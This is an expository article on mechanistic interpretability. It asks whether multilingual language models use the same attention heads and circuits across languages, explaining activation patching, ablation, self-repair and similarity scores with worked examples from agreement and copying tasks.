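# Do Multilingual Language Models Use the Same Circuits in Every Language? Structural Similarity and Causal Necessity

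## Language models, circuits and what sharing between languages could mean

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages that can continue text in any of them. Given "The keys to the cabinet", it should rank "are" above "is" as the next word, and given "Las llaves del armario", it should rank "son" above "es". This is subject-verb agreement, in which the verb takes its number from the subject, here the keys, even though a singular noun is closer to it. English and Spanish text both pass through all of the same weights, but the network might still contain one mechanism for agreement, a separate mechanism for each language, or some mixture.

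Whether a model uses the same circuits in every language determines whether an analysis or a correction made in English holds in other languages. Developers can correct a wrong fact by changing a few of a model's weights, and Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, tested how well such corrections carry over to other languages. They edited Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in English only. With the most effective method on one set of facts, the new answer outranked the old one in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German and 54% in Urdu. The same concern applies to safety training. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared the internal direction that separates unsafe from safe requests in English with its counterpart in languages such as Hausa and Swahili, and in most cases found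 no useful alignment.

### How a transformer predicts the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens. These are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Two forms of the same verb may split into tokens differently. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, a study of agreement in 29 languages, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Spanish verb "meter" (to put). "Meto" (I put) splits into "met" and "o", and "metes" (you put) into "met" and "es", so only the last token differs. But "conozco" (I know) splits into three tokens and "conoces" (you know) into two, so their tokens don't line up. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the final token alone.

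The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of this process. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one part's contribution and then run the rest of the computation.

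Attention heads move information between tokens. For the current token i, a head computes a weight A_ij for each token j up to that point. These weights sum to one and make up the attention pattern. The head then adds to the stream at i the vector

h_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the stream at token j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed in training. The pattern A determines where the head reads. The two matrices determine what it copies and in what form, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two matters are separable: two heads can read from the same word and carry off different information. The matrices are also the same for every language, whereas the head computes its pattern afresh for each sentence.

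Feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), transform each token's vector separately. Each neuron in these layers computes one number from the token's vector, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. For subject-verb agreement, the logit difference is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", or in Spanish, the logit of "son" minus the logit of "es".

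So a model could get from "keys" to "are" as follows. The stream at "keys" holds the information that the noun is plural. A head at "cabinet", the last token, reads that information from "keys" and copies it over. Feed-forward neurons at "cabinet" then make "are" more likely and "is" less likely. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found heads and feed-forward neurons playing roles much like these in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, for both English and Spanish.

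One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers work instead with features, which are directions in the space of activations (the values inside the network during a run). Ideally, each feature stands for one property, such as "plural". A common way to find features is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied dictionaries of 16,384 features, with roughly 10 to 20 active at a time. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports features for number, gender and tense that many languages share. But a feature's label can mislead. Karne found that features an automatic labeller had described by their meaning failed to respond up to four times as often when the same content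 was in Serbian as when it was reworded in English.

### Circuits, and how to test them

A component here is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, a neuron, a whole feed-forward layer or a feature. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a given task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a practical definition of a circuit as a sparse part of the network that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. For example, in Pythia-410m, a small research model, the 384 attention heads and the feed-forward layers have 80,581 possible connections. On a simple copying task, the circuit that Makou and colleagues used to set their search threshold kept 4.3% of them.

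How much a circuit recovers depends on the yardstick. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside models, define faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is a logit difference and "nothing" means the model with every component switched off. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model.

To find out what a component contributes, researchers have to intervene on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing the component's contribution and seeing what the model can no longer do. Researchers can replace the component's output with zeros, its average over many texts, or its value on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning inside a network, and that values from a real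 input are less likely to push the model into states it never normally enters.

Activation patching builds on that last option. It needs a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under study, such as "The keys to the cabinet" (the clean prompt) and "The key to the cabinet" (the corrupted one). The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the output of every component, then runs the corrupted prompt to get a baseline. Finally, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again with one head's output replaced by its saved clean value. Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and +1 after the patch. Patching the head has then recovered (1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)), or two thirds, of the gap. Gidi and colleagues use this measure where a language has two distinct verb forms to contrast.

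The choice of pair limits what patching can find. Components that prepare for a verb of any kind behave alike on "key" and "keys", so patching with this pair will miss them however much the model depends on them. In a bilingual example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the parts that deal with the language of the prompt.

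Inserting clean values into the corrupted run (denoising) tests causal sufficiency, meaning whether a component's value, placed in that context, restores the right verb. Inserting corrupted values into the clean run (noising, a form of ablation) tests causal necessity, meaning whether the right verb is lost. Neither result implies the other. Suppose two heads both carry the plural of "keys" to the end of the sentence, and either signal is enough to produce "are". Corrupting one head changes nothing, so neither looks necessary, yet restoring either one brings back "are". If the later neurons instead respond only when both signals are plural, corrupting either head destroys the agreement, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

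### Scores for comparing languages

Run over every head, a patching experiment yields one number per head for English and one per head for Spanish. To compare the two lists, researchers mostly use three scores. Cosine similarity is

Σ x_i·y_i / (√Σ x_i² · √Σ y_i²)

and equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It is the usual choice for comparing directions inside a model. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, the safety directions for English and Swahili in a Llama model reach a cosine of 0.46, an exception among values that mostly lie near zero or below it.

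Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average. It is high when the heads that stand out in one language also stand out in the other. Gidi and colleagues apply it to the absolute size of each head's effect to compare where the important heads are. The drawback is that a head that promotes the right verb in Spanish and suppresses it in Polish counts as a match.

Jaccard similarity is the number of members two sets have in common divided by the number of distinct members across both. If the 20 most important heads for English and the 20 for Spanish have 10 in common, the score is 10/30, or 0.33, even though half of each list is shared. The score ignores how important each head is within its list.

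These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. Karne found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.39 between the features active on an English sentence and those active on its Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) counted how often each head of BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, contributed heavily to completing sentences like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" with the right name. The counts for the English and Chinese versions of this task had a Pearson correlation of 0.72, but the correlation between two quite different English tasks was still 0.48. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some heads are important for almost everything.

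The same score can also summarise different kinds of evidence. It measures structural similarity when it is computed from attention patterns, activations or features, which nobody has yet shown to affect the model's output. If it is computed from the effects of patching or ablation, it compares causal roles.

### Five meanings of "the same circuit"

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what could make circuits in two different models the same, and lists five ways they might correspond: function, position, when they emerge during training, how they relate to other components, and the geometry of their weights or activations. Position is a weak guide when comparing separately trained models, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. It is more informative within one multilingual model. Head 7 in layer 13,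 for example, has the same weights whether the sentence is English or Spanish, so the two languages can literally share it. Even then, "shared" can refer to five different claims.

| Claim | What it means for "are" and "son" | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Same active components | The components with large outputs on the English sentence also have large outputs on the Spanish one | Compare sets or levels of activity |
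| Same attention | A head reads from the same kind of token in both, such as the subject noun | Compare attention patterns |
| Shared necessity | Removing a component hurts "are" against "is" and also "son" against "es" | Ablate it in each language |
| Interchangeable values | A plural value saved from the English run raises "son" in a Spanish sentence with a singular subject | Patch from one language into the other |
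| Same algorithm | Both languages go through the same steps, possibly in different components | Work out each circuit and compare the steps |

Agreement shows how a head's activity can match across languages while its attention differs. The Spanish article "las" is marked as plural, but English "the" is not, so one head might be highly active in both sentences while reading from "keys" in English and from "las" in Spanish. Matching activity is also weak evidence that safety training will carry over between languages. *Who Bridges Safety? (2026)* derives that safety training in well-resourced languages is not guaranteed to help another language, even if they share active components. The shared components must also take part in that language's safety computation, and the training must change them in a way that helps.

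Suppose the head reads from the subject noun in both languages, "keys" in English and "llaves" in Spanish. It may copy the noun's grammatical number in English but only its topic in Spanish, where a different head supplies the number. Removing the head would then impair the model's prediction of "are" but not of "son". Trott likewise treats his own measurements of attention as a precondition for establishing a head's function, not as proof of it.

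A head can be necessary in two languages without its values being interchangeable between them. It might write "plural" along one direction in English and another in Spanish, with separate downstream neurons reading each. Ablating the head would then do damage in both languages, but patching its English value into the Spanish sentence would not make "son" more likely, because the Spanish neurons do not respond to the English direction. Gemma 2B apparently does not work this way, since Ferrando and Costa-jussà could flip the number of a Spanish verb with a direction they had found in English sentences.

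A successful exchange also does not show that the model uses the same algorithm in both languages. One head could read the plural from the English noun and another from the Spanish article. If both write it in the same form, a later neuron will respond to either value in the same way, even though the earlier steps differ.

The same algorithm can also run on different parts. English agreement could depend on one head and its neurons, and Spanish agreement on another head and other neurons, with both sets doing the same two jobs in the same order. No component would then be necessary in both languages. Zhang and colleagues found something close to this in two models with the same architecture, one trained on English and the other on Chinese. The models solved the Susan-and-Mary task by largely the same steps. Circuits for one task may differ even within a single language and model. Makou and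 colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five English-trained models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in their connections, but circuits that worked for one group of words mostly worked for the others too. A smaller test on English agreement gave the same pattern. Low overlap between an English circuit and a Spanish one is therefore weak evidence that the model handles agreement in two different ways.

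## Why similar attention does not show that a head is needed

A head that attends to the subject noun in English, Spanish and Polish may still not be needed for agreement in all three. To see why, take the formula for a head's output and move the two fixed matrices inside the sum:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j, where v_j = W_O · W_V · x_j

The value vector v_j is what the head would add to the stream if it put all its attention on token j. The weight A_ij only scales that vector.

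To work out how far the head pushes the model towards "are", let d be the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of "are", minus the one it uses for "is". The logit difference is the dot product of d with the final stream. The stream is a sum, so the head's own share of the logit difference is

d · h_i = Σ_j A_ij · (d · v_j)

This is the head's direct effect. The model rescales the stream just before it computes the logits, and the equation is exact only if that scale stays fixed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) contrast the direct effect with the total effect, the change in the output when a researcher replaces a component's value and lets every later component react. Ablation measures the total effect. Attention similarity compares only the weights A_ij and leaves out the value vectors, the direction d and everything downstream.

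### Three languages with the same attention

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the subject in each of three languages, and the other 0.2 on tokens whose value vectors have no component along d. In each language, the model's logit for the correct verb form is 3.0 higher than its logit for the incorrect form. A researcher then sets the head's output to zero.

| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
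|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the subject | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Projection of the subject's value vector on d | 3.0 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Direct effect of the head | 2.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Restored by a backup head | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Cost of removing the head | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Logit difference that remains | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The attention similarity between any two of these languages is 1, but only language A depends heavily on the head. In language B, the head attends to the right word but copies almost no information relevant to the verb's number. In language C, it copies the right information, but another head supplies most of that information when the first is ablated. If we used only ablation, we would group languages B and C together, even though the head's direct effect is twelve times larger in C.

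### What the head copies

In real models, value vectors differ enough for this to matter. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, fed 992 Wikipedia extracts to BERT, an early Google language model, and compared the attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that the heads added up. Many heads gave a lot of attention to the marker that separates passages in BERT's input. But the marker's value vectors tended to be shortest where the attention was highest (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words), so the marker contributed little to the output. Frequent words also had shorter value vectors, though the attention they received was almost unrelated to their frequency.

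Kobayashi and colleagues say the separator result supports an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the marker when no other token is useful to them. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found the same in a simplified mathematical model, where heads not focused on the relevant token had to spread their attention over irrelevant ones. In language models that process text from left to right, this spare attention usually goes to the first token, because every later token can attend to it.

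Attention to the first token inflates similarity scores. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token in both English and Spanish, and the remaining 0.1 on "keys" in English but on "armario" (cabinet) in Spanish. The cosine similarity between the two patterns is about 0.99, but it falls to 0 if the researcher excludes the first token.

Weighting attention by the length of the value vector would identify many parked heads, but it could miss the case of language B. A head can copy a long vector that carries the topic of the sentence and is orthogonal to d. To detect this, one has to project the vector onto d or intervene on the head.

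Other heads have similar attention patterns across languages because their patterns are similar on any input. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate from English into Russian, German and French. Some heads gave their largest weight to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, and that weight averaged more than 0.8. A head that always attends to the previous token will have nearly the same pattern in English and Polish, and on any two unrelated sentences. It may well be important, as many of these heads were for translation, but its pattern is not evidence that it handles agreement.

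Voita and colleagues guarded against this when they looked for heads that track grammar. They counted a head only if it found the related word at least 10% more often than a rule that always guessed the most common distance. In the English-Russian model trained on a standard translation dataset, the best head for finding a noun's adjective was right 74% of the time, only slightly more often than the rule, which was right 72% of the time. For finding a verb's subject, the best head was right 45% of the time and the rule 35%.

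### Redundant heads

Language C is an example of redundancy, which researchers first noticed when they tried to make models smaller. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed the heads of an English-French translation model one at a time. Of the 96 heads in the part of the encoder they examined, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and for 4 of those 8, quality improved. They could remove about 20% of all the model's heads at once, and about 40% of BERT's, before performance began to fall sharply.

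So most heads could be removed individually, but not all together. When Michel and colleagues left a single head in one layer that connects the French output to the English input, the model's BLEU, a standard translation score, fell by at least 13.5 points from about 36.

Voita and colleagues went further and removed 38 of 48 encoder heads, which lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. But they kept training the encoder as they removed heads, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed ones had done. The original model may therefore still have used those 38 heads, even though a translation model can manage with 10. Their study also gives a reason not to judge heads by how sharp their attention is. In the first layer, the head with the largest estimated contribution to the output had fairly diffuse attention, which tended to favour the rarest words in the sentence.

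Later authors read these results as evidence of redundancy. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites both, along with newer work in which a head's effect depends on the context and on the other heads. The simplified model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* may explain the numbers. When it had H heads and F hidden features to learn, about H − F heads could be removed with little loss.

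### Self-repair

Two heads may always do the same work, or a later component may change what it does because an earlier one is missing. The second case is called self-repair, and the components that take over are often called backup heads. Researchers first saw it in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, when it predicted the recipient's name in sentences like "Susan gave a drink to Mary." Three heads copy that name to the output, and when researchers remove them, later heads partly compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this compensation to two heads that normally make the copied name less likely, and that do so less when there is less copying to counteract.

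McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When the replaced layer was at middle depth, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, partly because another attention layer contributed more and partly because late feed-forward layers suppressed the favoured answer less. Self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training. This rules out dropout, which some researchers had suspected was the cause, as a general explanation.

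Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the exercise with single heads and ordinary text, running a million tokens through several of their models. They define

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

For the logit difference in language C, this is −0.4 − (−2.4) = 2.0. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

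Rushing and Nanda also found that part of self-repair is an arithmetical by-product of rescaling. When a researcher removes a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, the stream gets shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number when it rescales the stream, so the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges everything by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so the loss is 0.21 rather than 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. They estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. It matters less for a logit difference, which is usually smaller than a logit. If the head contributed 0.5 to a difference of 3.0, removing it would reduce the difference by 0.45 after the same 2% rescaling.

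Variability in how a model compensates for a removed head may be the biggest problem for comparisons between languages. In one small model, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most for a certain head on each token. No neuron made the list for more than 16% of the tokens. If compensation depends this much on the prompt within English, it could easily differ between an English sentence and its Spanish translation, even when the head does the same thing in both.

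### Heads chosen for their attention

A direct test is to pick heads, such as induction heads, purely by their attention pattern and measure how well the model performs without them. When a token occurs for the second time, induction heads attend to whatever followed it the first time, which lets the model continue a repeated passage. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) gave six models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The gain from repetition is how much better a model predicts the copy than the original. In each model, Wang froze the outputs of the five heads with the strongest induction attention at their average values.

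| Model | Share of the gain destroyed |
|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | 3.6% |
| GPT-2-medium | 4.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | 60.8% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% |

The last figure deserves little weight because random sets of 32 heads in GPT-Neo typically destroyed 63.5% or more of the gain, and Wang reports the model as a caveat. Even without GPT-Neo, heads chosen by the same rule range from nearly irrelevant to responsible for most of the behaviour.

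Redundancy explains at least some of this. Wang used the weights of GPT-2 Small to find a group of 30 closely connected heads, including all five induction heads. Removing the whole group destroyed 94.7% of the gain. Removing only the other 25 destroyed 72.9%, so the separate losses from removing the induction heads and the other 25 add up to well over 94.7%. Within those 25, removing one head that reads the previous token destroyed 1.9% and removing the remaining 24 destroyed 13.5%, so testing them separately would not have revealed the 72.9% loss from removing them together.

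Rushing and Nanda had remarked in passing that induction heads did not seem to undergo self-repair. The results for the two larger GPT-2 models suggest that such heads can still be replaceable. Wang's experiment does not show whether other heads were already copying before the ablation or began to contribute more after it.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model 500 words in random order, repeated one of them, and recorded the probability the model gave to the word that had originally followed it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, this probability was 0.00417 after they removed the strongest induction head and 0.00018 after they removed a hundred. In Llama, it fell only from 0.00065 to 0.00060, although Llama's heads had a higher average induction score (0.31 against Qwen's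 0.26). Llama hardly favoured the following word to begin with, so removing heads could not lower the probability much. Removing random heads raised the probability in nearly every model, which led Bajaj and colleagues to suggest that some other heads work against this kind of copying.

### The choice of replacement

The effect of removing a head also depends on what replaces its output. Suppose that in language A the head contributes +2.4 to the logit difference when the subject is plural and −2.4 when it is singular. On a plural sentence, replacing the output with zeros lowers the logit difference by 2.4. Replacing it with the average over a corpus with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects has the same effect, because that average is zero along d. If three quarters of the subjects are plural, the average contribution is +1.2 and the logit difference falls by only 1.2. Replacing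 the output with its value on the matching singular sentence lowers the logit difference by 4.8, which is enough to make the model choose the wrong verb.

These numbers are all correct, but they cannot be compared with each other. The corpus average is especially likely to mislead in multilingual work. If the Spanish corpus contains more plural subjects than the English one, the same head will seem less important in Spanish. If researchers use an English average to ablate a Spanish sentence, some of the damage may come from inserting traces of English. Wang addressed the equivalent problem in English by averaging over repeated random blocks for the copying test and over ordinary text when measuring general damage.

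Wang prefers replacing a head's output with its average rather than with zeros, because later layers have adapted to that average and removing it causes damage unrelated to the head's task. Zeros also tend to disturb the rescaling step most. Rushing and Nanda removed one late head of Pythia-160m on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they used zeros, the rescaling enlarged the remaining contributions on all of these tokens, compared with 98.75% for averages and 90.66% for values from other text. Replacing another head's output with zeros sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been promoting that token. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, recommends zeros only when there is no contrasting prompt to take values from.

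The term "mean ablation" can mislead because *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, uses it for a different method. That method leaves the value vectors unchanged and makes the head attend equally to every visible token. On a five-word sentence, each word then gets 0.2 of the attention. In language A the head would still contribute 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6, so the drop would be 1.8. This tests whether the attention pattern matters, which is a narrower test than removing the head.

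### Different attention, same effect

A head can also attend differently in two languages and be equally important in both. If d · v_j has the same value c for every token the head can attend to, the direct effect is c · Σ_j A_ij = c, because the attention weights sum to one. The direct effect then doesn't depend on the attention pattern.

A similar issue underlies a 2019 dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence, with one attention layer on top. One of these networks correctly classified a film review as negative while attending mainly to the word "waste". A very different attention pattern, centred on "was", gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the attention weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also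 found that attention agreed weakly with other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews, its rank correlation with one such measure was about 0.37 for the recurrent networks, but about 0.65 for simpler networks that processed each word separately. A likely reason is that a recurrent network has already mixed information from the whole review into every word's vector, so it matters less which word gets the most attention. Transformers also mix information between words.

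Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the swapped patterns. Jain and Wallace had chosen a new pattern for each review separately, without showing that any trained network would produce such patterns, and a second explanation does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention. On one set of news articles, a network forced to attend equally to every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. They also found that a simpler network did better when given the learned weights than with equal weights, so the learned patterns were not arbitrary.

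The debate was partly about what "explanation" means. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) assumed the goal was to find the most important input words, and recommended methods other than attention that were designed for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, still described the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon. However, researchers studying shared circuits no longer need to resolve it, because they can ablate each head instead of arguing from its attention weights.

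Word order is a more ordinary cause of differences in attention. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head at the last word has to attend three words back to find the subject. In the Finnish equivalent, "Kaapin avaimet" (literally "the cabinet's keys"), the subject is the last word. A head that finds the subject in both languages will have quite different attention patterns when they are compared by position or distance. Its direct effect will still be the same if the two value vectors project equally on the directions that separate the singular and plural verbs.

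When a word is split into several tokens, adding up the attention on them can also hide differences in the head's direct effect. Suppose the tokenizer splits "avaimet" ("keys") into "avaim" and "et", which contains the plural ending, and the head puts 0.4 of its attention on each. The total is 0.8, the same as if the head had put 0.8 on a single token for "keys". But in a left-to-right model, the vector at "avaim" cannot contain anything from "et", which comes later. If only "et" carries the plural, with a projection of 3.0, the direct effect is 0.4 × 3.0 = 1.2, instead of the 2.4 from a single token. If the head puts all 0.8 on "et", the direct effect is 2.4 again, though the total attention is the same.

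Before comparing attention patterns, researchers must decide which tokens correspond. When two prompts differ in length, the *reward-lens* library copies values position by position until the shorter one ends. Between translations, this would pair the wrong words. The fourth word of "The keys to the cabinet" is "the", while the fourth word of "Las llaves del armario" is "armario". Attention does not reliably show which words match either. In an example from Kobayashi and colleagues, a German-English translation model had just received "a" as input and was about to produce "student". Its earlier layers attended to "ein", the German for "a", and its later layers attended to "Schüler", the German for "student".

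### Why patching and ablation disagree

Interventions avoid many of these problems, but they do not all measure the same thing. Suppose again that the head in language C contributes +2.4 for a plural subject and −2.4 for a singular one, and that the backup head becomes active only when the first head gives no information about number. On the singular sentence the logit difference is −3.0. Patching in the head's plural value raises it by 4.8, to +1.8, which recovers 80% of the gap between the two sentences. The head looks decisive in this test, but zeroing it on the plural sentence lowers the logit difference by only 0.4, which makes it look almost irrelevant.

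Inserting the singular value into the plural sentence causes a drop of 4.8, because the head still supplies information, although it is wrong, and the backup head stays inactive. This drop is twelve times the one from zeroing, even though both interventions test necessity. A backup head that worked out the number independently would reduce the drop in both cases. The outcome depends on what the backup head responds to, which neither the attention pattern nor a single ablation shows.

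Disagreement can also arise without any backup, because components work in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting either component stops the model from producing "Prize". But in a prompt of random words, restoring the neuron's clean value brings back "Prize" while restoring the head's does not, because the neuron's value already reflects both words.

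Patching may also fail because the inserted value does not fit its new context, or because the model spreads the information over several components. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore recommends combining patching with ablation and using patches from unrelated states as a control. A study that patched heads in English and ablated them in Spanish could easily report two circuits when the model uses the same one for both languages.

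## Comparing attention and activations across languages without intervening

Much of the early evidence that languages share parts of a model came from multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in 104 languages. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) tested whether the model's activations encode grammar in the same way across languages. Linguists can draw a sentence as a tree, with a link from each word to the word it depends on. Chi and colleagues trained a probe to recover the distances between words in this tree. The probe is a matrix B that transforms each word's activation vector h, trained so that the squared distance ‖B·h_i − B·h_j‖² matches the number of links between words i and j.

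On average across 11 languages, a probe trained on the tested language recovered 76.8% of the links, and a probe trained only on the other ten recovered 70.4%. The figure was 52.9% for a copy of the model whose layers had random weights. Probes trained on languages that put adjectives before nouns worked about as well for French adjectives that follow their noun as for those that precede it, so the shared encoding does not depend on a shared word order. However, a probe shows only that researchers can extract the information, and the model's later layers may not use it.

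Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied multilingual BERT in 18 languages and found that the same attention heads often track a given grammatical relation across languages (*Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*). *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) reports that the same heads track subjects across languages, except in Japanese, perhaps because Japanese puts the object before the verb. Neither result shows that the model needs those heads, because attention weights don't measure what information a head copies.

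### Attention to causes and effects in Chinese and English

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, compared English and Chinese in more detail. They wrote 400 short causal chains in closely matched versions of the two languages. Each chain, such as "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", was followed by a prompt to complete, such as "Therefore, if toaster heats, the final result is". They mainly studied Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small Chinese model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads, which completed about 91% of the chains correctly in either language.

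They divided each chain and its question into 13 syntactic parts, such as the subject of the cause or the word "then". For each head, they measured how much attention a part c receives from later tokens. Because each token's attention weights sum to one, their formula simplifies to

r_c = average over tokens i in c of (Σ_{j>i} A_ji / number of tokens after i)

where A_ji is the weight that the later token j gives to token i. They then added up r_c over the 16 heads in each layer. This means that two languages could have the same total in a layer while relying on different heads.

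Across the layers, the attention curves for most parts had similar shapes in English and Chinese. In both languages, subjects received more attention than verbs, and attention to the subject of the final effect peaked at layers 17 and 18. "Once" also received more attention than "then", perhaps only because "once" opens the chain and so receives spare attention. But subjects, "once" and "if" received more attention in Chinese, while verbs, "then" and "therefore" received more in English.

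Wang and colleagues then grouped the words into three segments: the cause, the intermediate effect and the final effect. In Chinese, the cause received the most attention and the final effect the least. In English, attention was more even, and the effects received more than the cause. The model's attention therefore seems similar in the two languages when subjects and verbs are followed through the layers, but different when causes and effects are compared. Part of this contrast arises because the first comparison looks at the shape of attention across layers and the second at its amount. Grouping words can also change the result by itself. For example, if "toaster" and "heats" received 0.06 and 0.02 in Chinese and 0.04 each in English, attention to each word would differ between the languages, but the segment average would be 0.04 in both.

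The choice of score matters too. Wang and colleagues put each language's segment results into a table of 24 layers by 3 segments and compared the tables using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method finds the weighted combinations of columns in each table that correlate best across the two tables. English and Chinese scored 0.73. Reversing the chain to state the final effect first changed the attention more than switching language did. The forward and reversed versions scored 0.64 in English and 0.46 in Chinese.

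By this score, the languages look fairly similar even for the causal segments. But SVCCA cannot detect the difference that Wang and colleagues emphasise. If Chinese attention to the cause followed the English curve for the final effect, and vice versa, the score would still be a perfect 1, because the method can match any column with any other.

Wang and colleagues also note that accuracy follows the same order as the SVCCA scores. It fell to 88.5% on reversed English chains and to about 77% on reversed Chinese ones, and they conclude that how attention develops across layers is critical to the reasoning. Their results for a larger model count against this. In Qwen1.5-7B, attention also shifts considerably when the chain is reversed, especially in Chinese, yet accuracy on the Chinese chains rose from 93.5% to 95.5%. Researchers would have to change the attention and measure the result to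 tell whether the shift caused the smaller model's errors or an unfamiliar word order caused both.

Keeping the attended words fixed avoids the grouping problem. *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026) compares attention while a model translates the same English sentence into different languages. Averaging the attention over the output words gives each target language a distribution over the same English tokens. In the examples shown, these distributions are close for similar languages and clearly different for others. The averaging also discards information about which output word attended to which English word.

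### The same language in two scripts

If a model's activations differ between English and Russian, the cause could be the alphabet, the grammar, the wording or how the model represents meaning. Karne separated these causes using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one into the other without losing information, so a sentence can change script while its language, wording and meaning stay the same. Russian written in Latin letters would be less suitable because models rarely encounter such text, and any difference in activations might only reflect that rarity.

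Karne prepared 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Karne paired each version with a paraphrase checked by native speakers and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script. Karne then ran all 3,600 texts through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the last token in each of 62 layers.

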